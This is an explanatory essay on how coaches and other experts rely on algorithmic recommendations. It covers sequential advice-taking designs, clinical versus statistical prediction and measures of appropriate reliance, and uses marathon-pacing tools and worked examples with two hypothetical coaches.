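# How coaches and other experts use algorithmic recommendations, and whether their trust is well calibrated

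## Experts, recommendations and the final decision

Coaches, doctors, judges and case workers increasingly have a computer's recommendation when they make decisions. A recommender is a system that predicts an outcome or proposes an action for a particular case and leaves the final decision to a person. An expert is someone with training and practice in that kind of decision, unlike a lay participant, such as a member of the public paid to take part in an online experiment. Researchers distinguish trust, the expert's belief that the system will help when the outcome is uncertain, from reliance, which is how closely the expert's final decision follows the recommendation. Much of their work examines whether that trust is well placed and whether the recommendations improve decisions.

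Suppose, for example, that a running coach must set a target pace for a runner whose marathon is in three weeks. The case is this runner on this course, with a training log, some earlier results and any other relevant information. The coach's first judgement is a finish of 3 hours 30 minutes, or about 4:59 per kilometre. A prediction tool then gives a recommendation of 3:20, about 4:44 per kilometre. After reconsidering, the coach makes a final decision of 3:26, about 4:53 per kilometre. This counts as a partial override because it differs from the recommendation. The outcome is the runner's result in the race.

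Even here the recommendation differs from the decision, because the tool predicted a finishing time of 3:20 and the coach has to choose a pace. A runner who starts slightly too slowly loses a minute or two, while one who starts too fast risks "hitting the wall", a late collapse that can lose far more time. So a coach could believe the prediction completely and still tell the runner to start more slowly. Anyone who later compares the coach's pace with the predicted time would record an override, and might wrongly attribute it to distrust.

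### What a professional recommender does

Some recommenders only predict, as the coach's tool does, while others rank options or propose an action. *Pace My Race* (Berndsen, Smyth and Lawlor, 2019) describes a system that proposes actions, advising marathon runners on pace at critical points during the race. *A Systematic Review and Taxonomy of Explanations* (Nunes and Jannach, 2020) uses "advice-giving systems" as a broader term that includes the medical expert systems of earlier decades, decision-support software and online shop recommenders. The systems it reviews pick or rank options from a limited set, and the user is usually responsible for the final decision.

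The method behind a recommendation can be simple. *Sports Recommender Systems* (Felfernig, Wundara and colleagues, 2023) gives an example that recommends training paces by finding a similar past runner. The current runner did the first week's two sessions at 8.0 and 7.5 minutes per kilometre. One past runner did them at 7.75 and 7.5, and another at 8.5 and 8.0. The first is the closer match, so the system recommends that runner's second-week paces, 6.75 and 6.5. The figures are illustrative, but they show why a coach should review the recommendation, since few coaches would ask a runner to speed up by 75 seconds per kilometre in a week.

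Consumer recommenders work on similar principles. Felfernig and colleagues describe them as helping people find items in a large catalogue, on sites such as Amazon, Netflix and YouTube. A viewer who accepts a poor film suggestion loses an evening, and is the best judge of their own taste. A coach decides for someone else, who will run the 42 kilometres and may want to know afterwards why the pace was wrong. A film recommendation succeeds if the viewer enjoys the film, but a coach's recommendation can be checked against the runner's result, which matters because a coach can enjoy using a tool that makes runners slower.

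The coach may also have information that the tool lacks. The log shows a missed week but not the reason for it, and it may not record how this runner copes with being overtaken or that there is a new baby at home. In *Benefits of Human-AI Interaction for Expert Users Interacting with Prediction Models* (2024), coaches used this kind of knowledge about runners they knew. They rarely rely on marathon prediction tools when they plan a race.

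### Advice from the start, or after a first judgement

In a concurrent workflow, the expert sees the recommendation together with the case. In a sequential workflow, the expert records a judgement before seeing the recommendation, and may then revise it. *Not All Trust is the Same* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2026) calls these the 1-step and 2-step setups.

Recording a coach's judgement before showing the tool's advice lets researchers see whether the advice changed it. If a coach sees a recommendation of 3:20 and then writes down 3:20, the concurrent record doesn't show whether the coach would have chosen 3:20 anyway or would have said 3:30 without the tool. The sequential record does, because it includes the coach's first judgement. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) applies the same reasoning to trust. Once the first choice is known, a researcher can count how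 often people abandon it when the system recommends something else.

A concurrent design can still show the average effect of the advice if researchers give the tool to one group of coaches, withhold it from another and compare the two. To find out which coach changed which decision, and whether the change was for the better, they also need each coach's first judgement. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) adds a second use for that judgement. Researchers can calculate how well someone would do by combining the expert's own prediction with the system's in the best possible way, then compare the actual decisions with that result.

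Researchers have mostly settled on the sequential design. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments that used people's behaviour to measure whether they followed good advice and rejected bad advice. Twenty used a sequential protocol and four used a concurrent one, with some papers using both. Twenty of the 22 relied on lay users or crowd workers, so the standard method has rarely been used to study people like the coach.

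The sequential design comes from psychology, where researchers introduced it in the 1990s to study how people take advice from one another. In this design, called the judge-advisor system, a "judge" makes an estimate, receives an estimate from an "advisor", and then gives a final answer. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) uses software as the advisor. Participants read a profile of a person, made a yes-or-no prediction and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. They then saw the system's prediction with a written explanation, and predicted and rated their confidence again.

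When the answer is a number, the influence of advice can be measured by how far a person moves towards it. The coach went from 3:30 to 3:26 on advice of 3:20, which is four of a possible ten minutes, or 40%, and fairly ordinary. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* pooled 129 datasets with 17,296 people and found that they moved 32% of the way towards advisors whose descriptions suggested low quality, 37% when the description was neutral and 48% when it suggested high quality. According to the literature that *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) summarises, people often give less weight to advice that is far from their own first estimate, although clinicians in one experiment moved towards an algorithm's figure even when they had strongly disagreed with it.

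In experiments where people make a judgement, receive advice and then revise, committing to an answer first may itself change how they treat the advice. The results may therefore not apply to a coach who opens an app and sees the predicted time at once. *Annie, Are You Okay?* points out that most experiments study a single recommendation to accept or override, whereas a conversational system can elaborate, answer objections and restate its position over several turns.

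### Clinical and statistical prediction

Long before recommendations appeared on screens, psychologists were asking whether experts or formulas predict better. The American psychologist Paul Meehl set out the question in his 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, and its terms are still in use. Grove and Meehl's *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* later defined the clinical method as one in which a person combines the data by informal reflection, sometimes in discussion with colleagues. In the mechanical method, an equation or other fixed procedure combines the data. A clinical prediction in this sense doesn't have to involve a clinic, and the coach's prediction of 3:30 is one example.

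*The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) describes the earliest comparison that Meehl found, which concerned parole. In the 1920s the sociologist Ernest Burgess listed 21 factors, such as age, type of offence and whether the man had ever held a job, scored each one 0 or 1, and added them up. He then compared his totals with the opinions of two prison psychiatrists, using the records of 1,000 men who had come before the Illinois Parole Board. Burgess was right about 86% of the men he marked as unlikely to violate parole, and the psychiatrists were right about 85% and 80% of theirs. For the men marked as likely to violate, his figure was 51% and theirs were 30% and 51%. His advantage was modest, but he made a prediction for every man, using only addition, while the psychiatrists could answer "uncertain".

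Most later comparisons had similar results. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, a meta-analysis of studies of human health and behaviour published by Grove, Zald and colleagues in 2000, found that mechanical methods were about 10% more accurate than human judgment on average. Mechanical methods were substantially more accurate in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis. In most of the rest, the two were about equally accurate, and human judgment was substantially more accurate in only a small minority.

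Recht argues that this result follows almost by definition from the rules of the contest. Meehl compared the two methods on questions with a short list of possible answers, gave both the same data, and scored them on their average success. Suppose 100 runners have data that look identical to the tool, and 30 of them will beat 3:20. A forecaster gives each runner a probability of beating that time and is scored on the average squared error. If a share q of the runners succeed and the forecast is p for everyone, the average error is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which is smallest when p equals q. The best forecast is 0.3 for every runner, with an error of 0.21. Insight can't improve on this, because under the rules the forecaster must treat runners with identical data identically. The best prediction is the group's success rate, which statistical methods are designed to estimate from past cases.

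By the same arithmetic, an expert could beat the formula by using information missing from the data. Suppose such information lets the coach split the 100 runners into 50 with a 50% chance and 50 with a 10% chance. Forecasts of 0.5 and 0.1 then reduce the error to 0.17. The formula's advantage therefore depends on the expert having no useful extra information. It also depends on the future resembling the past. Recht notes that prediction rules often lose accuracy as populations change and that medical risk scores may go unrevised for decades.

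These comparisons all set a person alone against a formula alone, whereas the coach has the formula's answer and must decide what to do with it. The results are a reason to be wary of overriding the formula on a feeling, but they don't show whether this coach is wrong to override it for this runner.

### The broken leg

Meehl himself gave the standard example of a justified override. A formula gives a 90% probability that a professor will go to the cinema on a Friday, because that is how often he goes. This Friday he has a broken leg, and anyone who knows this will rightly lower the probability to nearly zero. The formula doesn't account for broken legs because they are too rare to have appeared in the data.

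The coach's equivalent of a broken leg might be a fever ten days before the race that the runner never entered in the training log. If the coach knows about the fever, setting a much slower pace than the tool predicts is good judgement. But few exceptions are as clear as a broken leg. An impression such as "she looked flat on Tuesday" also feels like private knowledge, and a coach who treats every such impression as a broken leg will discard much accurate advice.

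Meehl proposed checking an expert's certainty against their record, by collecting the cases in which the expert said "this one is different" and counting how often the expert was right. If those exceptions proved right less often than the formula's predictions, he thought they should be ignored. In his words, "always the actuary will have the final word." Recht objects that people such as doctors and judges often weigh benefits that no such tally includes, and that the person affected cares more about their own result than about the average. This is a fair objection to letting the tally decide everything, but it is weaker where the expert and the formula are predicting the same thing, such as a finish time.

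### What experts can learn from outcomes

Keeping count requires results, and many professions get few usable ones. Marathon coaches have an advantage because they get an exact finish time, but it comes weeks after the decision and is noisy. In *Prediction of Marathon Performance using Artificial Intelligence*, Lerebourg, Saboul and colleagues note that performance depends mainly on the athlete and the training, but also on factors outside the athlete's control, such as temperature and humidity. If the tool's 3:20 was exactly what this runner was capable of, and race-day luck scattered finish times around it with a standard deviation of eight minutes, about one race in four would still end closer to the coach's 3:30.

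The decision also shapes the result. A runner who is told to hold 4:53 per kilometre and does so finishes a marathon in 3:26. The coach's choice looks perfect, but nobody has learned whether the runner could have finished in 3:20. In other fields, the result of the alternative can never be observed. A parole board that keeps a man in prison never finds out whether he would have reoffended, and a psychiatrist who admits a depressed patient to prevent a suicide cannot know whether the patient would have survived at home.

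Laboratory studies get round this by using old cases whose outcomes are known. Researchers can then choose whether to give outcome feedback, which means telling participants the right answer after they decide. Spillner and colleagues asked 300 online participants to judge whether university students would graduate or drop out, and withheld feedback so that it would not influence their trust in the system. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) gives feedback on every decision: people decide alone, revise after the advice, learn whether they and the system were right, and then rate their trust from 0 to 10.

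The coach is worst off at that third stage. If the runner follows the tool's pace and collapses at 35 kilometres on an unseasonably hot day, the coach will probably trust the tool less, even though the heat may be entirely to blame. Such accidents would even out only over many cases. If a coach has ten marathon runners who each race twice a year, and overrides the tool a quarter of the time, the coach has only five overrides a year to learn from. The coach also never finds out what times those runners would have run at the tool's pace.

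## What it means for trust to be calibrated, and how it is measured

A coach who trusts the tool less after one runner collapses may still follow its prediction for the next runner, so researchers have to measure trust and reliance separately. The usual definitions come from work on autopilots, ships' navigation systems and factory controls. Lee and See reviewed that work in *Trust in automation* (2004) and defined trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the situation is uncertain and the person has something to lose. The agent can be a machine or a person.

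According to Lee and See, beliefs about a system produce trust, trust produces an intention to use the system, and that intention produces reliance if circumstances allow. For example, a coach who has seen a tool predict several races well may trust it and plan to use it for Sunday's marathon, but may answer from memory if the runner phones wanting a pace at once. Lee and See give similar cases of operators who trust an automatic control but have no time to engage it, or find that engaging it is more trouble than it is worth.

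People also commonly rely on advice they don't trust. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, give the example of a client who distrusts a bank adviser but decides that following the advice is still the best option. If a running club requires its coaches to set the tool's paces, even a coach who thinks the tool is useless will rely on it completely. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites several earlier studies in which people accepted advice from a system despite reservations about it. For this reason Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues, in *Under what influence*, object to the common practice of measuring trust by counting how often people change their answers.

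### Overall calibration and individual cases

Lee and See define calibration as the match between a person's trust in a system and what the system can do. People tend to misuse a system when they trust it beyond its abilities. Lee and See cite the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, who failed to notice a faulty navigation system while the ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground. Too little trust can lead people to reject useful help, as some paper mill operators did with automatic controllers.

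Trust that matches a tool's accuracy on average can still be too high or too low in particular cases. Suppose the tool predicts whether a runner will finish a marathon in under 3:30, and is right 80% of the time. It is right 95% of the time for the two-thirds of runners who have run a marathon before, but only 50% of the time for first-timers. A coach who gives every prediction 80% trust is perfectly calibrated on average, but trusts the tool too little with experienced runners and far too much with first-timers. This coach lacks what Lee and See call resolution and specificity. Resolution is how finely a person's trust distinguishes between levels of capability. Specificity is whether that trust attaches to a particular function of the system or a particular moment, rather than to the system as a whole.

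Some researchers measure calibration by subtracting a system's trustworthiness from the user's trust in it. Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi (2026), in *CRiDiT*, built a chatbot that estimates the user's trust and its own trustworthiness, each on a scale from 0 to 1. A difference above a chosen threshold counts as over-trust, and one equally far below zero counts as under-trust. Both numbers are estimates, however, and the designers have to decide how large a gap matters.

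Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, showed 418 lay people in the UK 15 predictions each about whether a skin lesion was a melanoma. For each case, participants rated their trust in the prediction and its trustworthiness, and estimated its quality. The researchers compared these ratings with the system's actual performance on the cases each participant saw. Participants barely distinguished between the three ratings, which suggests that asking people about trust and asking them about accuracy may produce much the same answer. Their calibration didn't improve over the 15 cases, but they had little chance to learn because only the researchers knew the true diagnoses.

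Appropriate reliance is about decisions, and what counts as appropriate depends on the kind of mistakes the system makes. Schemmer and colleagues distinguish random errors, which follow no pattern a person could detect, from systematic ones. If all the errors are random, the best policy is to always follow whichever is more accurate on average, the person or the system. If the system is right 99% of the time and the person 50% of the time, that means always following the system. Judging case by case only helps when the errors have a pattern the expert can see, such as the tool's weakness with first-time marathon runners.

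### The eight combinations

For a yes-or-no question, the expert's first judgement, the system's advice and the final decision can each be right or wrong, which gives eight combinations. Researchers label these combinations in three ways, which Raees and Papangelis call the traditional, appropriateness and dominance views.

| First judgement | Advice | Final decision | Traditional view | Appropriateness view | Dominance view |
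|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | Not counted | Detrimental reliance |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | Appropriate reliance | Not counted | Beneficial under-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance | Incorrect self-reliance | Detrimental self-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct AI reliance | Beneficial over-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | Incorrect AI reliance | Detrimental over-reliance |
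| Right | Wrong | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct self-reliance | Beneficial self-reliance |
| Right | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance | Not counted | Detrimental under-reliance |
| Right | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | Not counted | Beneficial reliance |

The traditional view ignores the first column, so it treats a doctor who abandoned a correct diagnosis on the system's advice the same as one whose initial diagnosis was the same wrong one the system gave. Schemmer and colleagues think this difference matters ethically as well as statistically, because only the first doctor would have been right without the system.

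Their own appropriateness view therefore keeps only the four combinations in which the expert and the system first disagreed. If the coach's first answer, the tool's recommendation and the coach's final answer are all yes, nobody can tell whether the coach relied on the tool. If the first two are yes and the coach then changes to no, that change is hard to call reliance. Leaving these cases out means the measure misses any harm done by false reassurance, such as when a doctor skips a test they would have ordered if the system hadn't agreed with them.

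The dominance view labels all eight, and considers whether the technology pushed the decision in a good or a bad direction. Its terms can confuse readers of the other literature, because a coach who drops a wrong answer for the tool's right one shows "beneficial over-reliance", while most researchers use over-reliance only for accepting wrong advice. This view also measures the system's influence with odds ratios instead of proportions (*Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*, 2024).

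### The formulas

Five measures appear again and again in this research.

| Measure | Formula |
|---|---|
| Relative AI reliance (RAIR) | Switches from a wrong answer to the system's right one ÷ cases where the expert was first wrong and the system right |
| Relative self-reliance (RSR) | Right answers kept against wrong advice ÷ cases where the expert was first right and the system wrong |
| Agreement fraction | Final decisions that match the recommendation ÷ all decisions |
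| Switch fraction | Changes from disagreeing to agreeing with the system ÷ all first disagreements |
| Weight of advice | Distance from first estimate to final estimate ÷ distance from first estimate to advice |

Campagner and colleagues list weaknesses of most of these measures. The agreement fraction does not account for the expert's initial judgment. The switch fraction counts a change for the worse the same as a change for the better. Weight of advice works only for numbers. Because its formula uses absolute distances, a coach who moved from 3:30 to 3:34 after advice of 3:20 would score 0.4, the same as a coach who moved from 3:30 to 3:26. The formula is also undefined when the advice equals the first estimate, because it divides by zero.

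### An example with 100 runners

Imagine two coaches, Ana and Ben, who each judge whether the same 100 runners will beat 3:30. Their first answers are identical. Coach and tool are both right about 60 runners, only the coach is right about 10, only the tool is right about 20, and neither is right about the last 10. So each coach alone would score 70 and the tool alone 80. Both coaches keep their answer whenever the tool agrees with it, and they differ only in how they handle the 30 disagreements. The final score is then

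60 + (10 × RSR) + (20 × RAIR).

Ana rarely abandons a right answer because of the tool's advice, but she often rejects that advice when she is wrong. Her RSR is 0.9 and her RAIR is 0.5, so she scores 60 + 9 + 10 = 79, one fewer than the tool alone. Ben's RSR is 0.7 and his RAIR is 0.8, so he scores 60 + 7 + 16 = 83. He achieves complementarity because he and the tool together score higher than either alone. The highest possible score is 90, because nothing prompts a coach to reconsider when the tool is wrong too.

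Neither RAIR nor RSR alone shows whether a coach beats the tool. Here that requires 10 × RSR + 20 × RAIR to exceed 20, so Ana, whose RSR is 0.9, would need a RAIR above 0.55. RAIR counts for twice as much as RSR only because the tool alone is right about twice as many runners as the coach alone. If the coach alone were right about 20 runners and the tool alone about 10, Ana would score 83 and Ben 82. A study that reports only the two ratios omits the counts a reader needs to tell which coach did better.

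The ratios can show whether a coach tells good advice from bad. When Ana disagrees with the tool, she follows it in 50% of the cases where it is right and 10% of those where it is wrong, a difference of 40 points. Ben's figures are 80% and 30%, a difference of 50. The difference would be zero for a coach who tossed a coin and for one who always followed the tool. Yet the coach who always followed the tool would score 80 and beat Ana, who has real insight into when the tool is wrong but overrides it too often to benefit from that insight.

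The other measures describe the same two coaches quite differently.

| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Final score | 79 | 83 |
| Agreement fraction | 81% | 89% |
| Switch fraction | 37% (11 of 30) | 63% (19 of 30) |
| Wrong recommendations accepted | 55% (11 of 20) | 65% (13 of 20) |
| Right recommendations rejected | 12.5% (10 of 80) | 5% (4 of 80) |

Ana would have done better by accepting every recommendation, yet on the traditional view her main fault is over-reliance, because she accepted 55% of the wrong recommendations and rejected only 12.5% of the right ones. A manager who read those figures might tell her to be more sceptical of the tool, but ten of the 11 wrong recommendations she accepted matched what she already thought.

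An overall score can also rise without anyone getting better at spotting errors. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) describes an experiment in which written explanations raised the share of appropriate decisions by 2.1 percentage points with one form of advice and 3.8 with another. But when the advice was wrong, participants overrode it 37.7% of the time with explanations and 40.0% without, a difference well within chance. Explanations had about the same effect on how often people followed the advice whether it was right or wrong.

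### Judging decisions with hindsight

These scores all depend on how each case turned out, which the expert didn't know when deciding. Suppose a tool is right 80% of the time, a coach is right 70% of the time, and nothing about a particular runner seems unusual. Following the tool is then sensible, but if the tool turns out to be wrong, the decision counts as over-reliance. A coach who overrides the tool for no good reason and happens to be right gets a better RSR.

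Fok and Weld, in *In Search of Verifiability* (2023), call this outcome-graded reliance. They prefer to grade the strategy, based on whether the person or the system was likely to do better when the decision was made. They add that people can have good reliance scores and still make bad decisions. In their example, two people sort images into 1,000 categories and can tell perfectly when the system is right. Both therefore have near-perfect reliance, but one is 82% accurate and the other 55%. Since both follow every right recommendation, the gap must come from the answers they choose when they reject a wrong one.

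Ben's record shows why the complaint about hindsight is fair. Suppose that the only clue available to the coaches is how complete the runner's training log is, and that the 30 disagreements divide like this:

| Training log | Only the tool right | Only the coach right |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 10 | 1 |
| Patchy | 6 | 2 |
| Mostly missing | 4 | 7 |

The best policy is to follow the tool when the log is complete or patchy and to override it when the log is mostly missing. This gets 10 + 6 + 7 = 23 disagreements right, for a total of 83. Ben followed this policy exactly. Among the disagreements, he still accepted three wrong recommendations and rejected four right ones, so neither his RAIR nor his RSR is perfect, but no coach with the same information could have chosen a better policy.

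*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, by Guo, Wu and colleagues, turns this idea into a measure. It defines the reliance level as the probability that a person goes with the system when the two disagree, and compares the person's score with three others:

- The baseline is the better of always following the system and never following it. For Ana and Ben it is 80.
- The benchmark is the expected score of an ideal decision-maker who sees the same information and makes the best use of it. With the training logs as the only clue, it is 83.
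- The third score is what that ideal decision-maker would get if forced to follow the system exactly as often as the real person did.

The gap between the benchmark and the third score is the reliance loss, which comes from following the system too often or too seldom. The gap between the third score and the person's own score is the discrimination loss, which comes from following the system in the wrong cases. Both losses are divided by the difference between the benchmark and the baseline, so a loss of 1 equals the entire possible gain from working together.

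Ana followed the tool in 11 of the 30 disagreements. The best way to use 11 acceptances is to follow the tool on the 11 complete logs, which gives a score of 79. Ana also scored 79, so her discrimination loss is zero, and her whole shortfall of four runners comes from following the tool too seldom. Dividing that shortfall by the three runners that could have been gained gives a reliance loss of 1.33. Ben has no loss of either kind. Ana needs to hear how accurate the tool is, because training her to spot its errors would not address her shortfall.

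The result depends heavily on the benchmark. If an ideal coach could foresee every outcome, the benchmark would be 90, and Ana's 11 acceptances would score 81 if perfectly placed. She would then lose nine runners by relying too little and two by choosing the wrong cases. Ben's 19 acceptances could have scored 89, so he would lose one runner by accepting the wrong number of recommendations and six by choosing the wrong cases, although he made the best decisions he could. Guo and colleagues recognise this problem, so they treat the all-knowing benchmark as an upper bound and get a lower bound by grouping similar cases and using only the average result for each group.

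They then reanalysed three online experiments. In one, by Bansal and colleagues, participants answered multiple-choice questions from a law school admission test with help from a system about as accurate as they were. Bansal's team had suspected that explanations made people rely on the system too much. The reanalysis found that participants did follow it more often than was ideal, but that this reduced their performance only slightly, and that most of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions. Hindsight inflates this kind of loss, as it did for Ben, but the authors report that their conclusions held when they used grouped cases.

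In another of the experiments, on spotting fake hotel reviews, the system was so much better than the participants that even an ideal decision-maker would have gained almost nothing from their opinions. Little can be learned from such a study about how people and systems complement each other. In the third, on predicting re-arrest, participants who gave their own answer before seeing the advice had a lower reliance loss than those who saw it at once, but a slightly higher discrimination loss. Answering first therefore seems to have brought their overall use of the advice closer to the right level without helping them tell good advice from bad.

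The framework assumes a choice between the expert's answer and the system's, so it can't score a coach who settles on 3:26 when the two answers are 3:30 and 3:20. A discrimination loss could also mean that the person misjudged either the system or their own ability, and these errors call for different remedies. Campagner and colleagues object that the measure rewards adopting right advice but leaves out rejecting wrong advice. That is true of the reliance level alone, but the discrimination loss rises when someone accepts a wrong recommendation over their own right answer.

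Benk and Sokol (2026) argue more broadly, in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, that calibration needs a right answer to compare the system with, and that many decisions have none that anyone could agree on. In their example, a hiker reaches a fork in the trail with a storm coming. A tool correctly identifies the shorter path and the hiker takes it, but the path has no trees for shelter, and the hiker slips in the rain and is hurt. The hiker was right to trust the tool about distance, but distance was the wrong basis for the choice. Benk and Sokol think Guo and colleagues' framework works only once somebody has settled what the decision is about. A predicted finish time can be checked after the race, but deciding whether a tired runner should enter at all is closer to the hiker's problem, and RAIR can't measure how well the coach handled it.

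### What researchers have measured so far

Raees and Papangelis's review of April 2026 shows that researchers have not settled on how to measure calibrated trust. Of its 22 experiments, ten take the traditional view, ten the appropriateness view and two the dominance view. The most common measure, used in 16 studies, is plain accuracy, which doesn't show whether people followed the advice. Thirteen studies measure over-reliance but only eight measure under-reliance, so these studies are more likely to detect someone like Ben, who accepts too much advice, than someone like Ana, who accepts too little. Some studies also use the same name for different quantities. The review's formula for over-reliance counts only the right answers that people abandoned for wrong advice, as a share of all initial disagreements with the advice. By that formula, Ana's over-reliance is 1 in 30, or 3%, not 55%.

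The studies average 309 participants, so sample size isn't their main weakness. According to the review, almost all participants were lay people, and in 45% of the studies the task was unrelated to what they knew. Seven studies used a simulated system. Most of the studies looked at single encounters, though an expert may use the same tool for years. The formulas don't require lay participants, but results from people guessing at unfamiliar tasks are weak evidence of how a cardiologist or a coach would score.

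Campagner and colleagues' study, published in February 2026, is a large exception. It applies measures based on the eight combinations to four experiments in medical diagnosis, covering MRI scans, heart tracings (ECGs), X-rays and endoscopy. In total, 330 clinicians, from trainees to sub-specialists, made over 15,000 decisions.

The clinicians' final decisions matched the system's up to 81% of the time. Ana's agreement fraction happens to be the same, but 70 of her 81 judgements already matched before she saw any advice. The researchers therefore also calculated an influence index, which measures how much agreement with the system rose between the first judgement and the final decision. The highest value was 0.27, for X-rays.

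The MRI readers tended to stick to their first answers. Campagner and colleagues measure this with an odds ratio that compares wrong answers kept despite correct advice with wrong answers corrected by following it. Ana, with ten of each, would score 1. The MRI readers scored 6.94. If such cases were a small share of all decisions, that corresponds to a RAIR of about 0.13, meaning that the clinicians made roughly one in eight of the corrections the advice offered. These experts under-relied on the advice, although over-reliance gets most of the attention in this field.

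The study also favors measures that use every decision, because RAIR and RSR use only some of them and are therefore less precise. Ana's RSR is based on ten runners, and it would have fallen to Ben's if she had answered differently on two of them. A real coach with 20 marathon results a year and the same proportions would see about two cases a year in which only the coach was right, and would need five years to collect ten. One of the study's alternatives is the average number of supported decisions needed to avoid one error that the expert would have made alone. It is about 11 for Ana and about eight for Ben, and a head coach could understand it without knowing the theory.

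### How well questionnaires predict reliance

Asking people how much they trust a system takes much less work than recording two decisions for every case, and 20 of the 22 studies in Raees and Papangelis's review include self-reports. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants answered a questionnaire about their trust in a system and their intention to rely on it. Their scores for intended reliance had a correlation of 0.425 with how often they followed its advice. If both measures roughly follow a bell curve, the higher scorer in a random pair of participants would also follow the advice more often about 64% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

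That is useful for comparing large groups, but poor for identifying which members of a coaching staff rely on a tool too much. It also predicts only how often people follow advice, not whether they follow the right advice. The same study found a weaker correlation, 0.26, between intended reliance and how often people used the system's explanations when deciding. People who consulted the underlying evidence tended to report lower reliance.

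A high score for complacency does not necessarily mean that a person will miss more of an automated system's failures. Lee and See describe a 1993 experiment in which Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman used a questionnaire designed to identify people who are complacent about automation. When the automation's reliability stayed constant, people with high scores detected 53.4% of its failures, while those with low scores detected 18.7%.

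## Coaches using recommendations in training and tactics

*Benefits of Human-AI Interaction for Expert Users Interacting with Prediction Models* reports the most direct experiment on coaches' trust in a recommender. Muijlwijk, Willemsen, Smyth and colleagues tested a prediction tool that let coaches indicate how much each of a runner's earlier races should count. They compared coaches who had this control with coaches who didn't.

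### Predicting from similar runners

Like the recommender of training paces described earlier, such tools base their advice on similar past runners, a method called case-based reasoning. Smyth and Cunningham's *Running with Cases* uses it to predict a challenging but achievable personal best and to recommend a race plan for it. Each case is a past runner with at least two marathons on record, one of them a personal best. For a new runner, the system finds people who ran a marathon other than their personal best with a similar finish time and pacing. It then bases its prediction on those people's personal bests.

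A prediction made this way is a target for a good day. Everyone in the collection has beaten their ordinary race at least once, so the system will nearly always predict an improvement, even for someone who will never beat their last race. A coach who sets a slower pace than the system predicts may be expecting an average day.

Suppose a runner has finished three marathons, in 3:40, 3:52 and 3:38, and the personal bests of similar runners give estimates of 3:30, 3:42 and 3:27 respectively. A simple version of the tool would average these estimates and predict 3:33. A coach who remembers that the runner had a stomach bug on the day of the 3:52 could set the importance of that race to zero, which would change the prediction to 3:28:30.

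The stomach bug is like Meehl's broken leg, except that it affected a past race rather than the one being predicted. The control lets the coach identify the misleading race and have the model calculate what difference that makes, instead of overriding the 3:33 prediction and guessing how much faster the runner could go.

A stubborn coach who already believed in 3:42 could also misuse the control by putting all the weight on the 3:52 race, which would make the tool predict 3:42. A researcher who measured reliance by agreement would record perfect reliance, even though the tool had no effect on the coach's prediction.

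### Accuracy, control and trust

The researchers held think-aloud sessions, in which coaches described their reasoning as they worked, and ran an online study. The coaches' changes made the model more accurate. Those who could make changes also trusted and accepted the resulting predictions more.

The gain probably came from what the coaches knew about their runners that wasn't in the race records. It might well disappear if coaches had to adjust predictions for strangers, and most laboratory studies use strangers' records.

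Coaches trusted the interactive tool more, but it gave them both a more accurate prediction and a say in it, so the comparison can't show which of the two raised their trust. Accuracy is the less obvious explanation, since a coach who sees a predicted time of 3:28 instead of 3:33 can't tell which is closer until the runner has raced. The coaches' changes may also have moved the predictions towards what they already thought, and people tend to find their own opinions convincing.

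Adding two more groups of coaches would help show whether trust rose because the predictions were more accurate or because coaches could adjust them. One group would see predictions that another well-informed coach had already adjusted, but couldn't change them. The other group could make adjustments, but these would barely affect the result. If trust rose as much in this second group as in the original one, accuracy would be unlikely to be the reason.

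Other research suggests that giving people control over an algorithm can either raise or lower their trust in it. According to *Forecasting* (2020), a broad review of forecasting research, people are less averse to algorithms when they can adjust the forecast, regardless of how much the tool lets them change it. But the running-coach paper cites work by Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2020) in which asking users for feedback on a model reduced their trust in it and made them think it was less accurate. Perhaps correcting a model draws attention to its mistakes.

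If control alone raises trust, a club could get its coaches to accept a poor tool by adding a slider. The extra trust would be calibrated only if it matched the gain in accuracy and was greatest for the runners about whom the coach has something useful to add. But a coach who met a runner last week may feel just as much in control as one who has trained the runner for years.

### What coaches want from data

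Interviews with coaches help explain why control appeals to them. Eindhoven University of Technology's *Health coach supported by interactive technology* summarises Heleen Rutjes's doctoral research there on why health coaches, such as dietitians and personal trainers, tend to ignore the data their clients collect. The coaches were generally willing to use tracking devices, but wanted to keep control over how the data were used. Rutjes then developed an interactive marathon tool, apparently an early version of the one in the experiment. The coaches who took part greatly valued being able to add their own knowledge.

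They complained that the data left out clients' motives and circumstances. A watch can show that a client never exercises on Thursdays, for example, but not that the client spends Thursdays visiting a parent in hospital. An earlier paper, *Beyond Behavior* (Rutjes, Willemsen and IJsselsteijn, 2019), explored coaches' views of technology through three qualitative studies. According to Class Central's summary of the conference talk, coaches worried that too much emphasis on behaviour would get in the way of understanding how clients live.

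*The Influence of Personal Health Data on the Health Coaching Process* examined how data affected the conversation in coaching sessions. Some coaches worked with clients they knew and others with strangers, and the data appeared either at the start of the session or halfway through. The researchers concluded that data are not "plug-and-play", because coach and client had to interpret the numbers together, and the client had a key role in explaining them. A recommender that produces a plan directly from watch data omits this joint interpretation.

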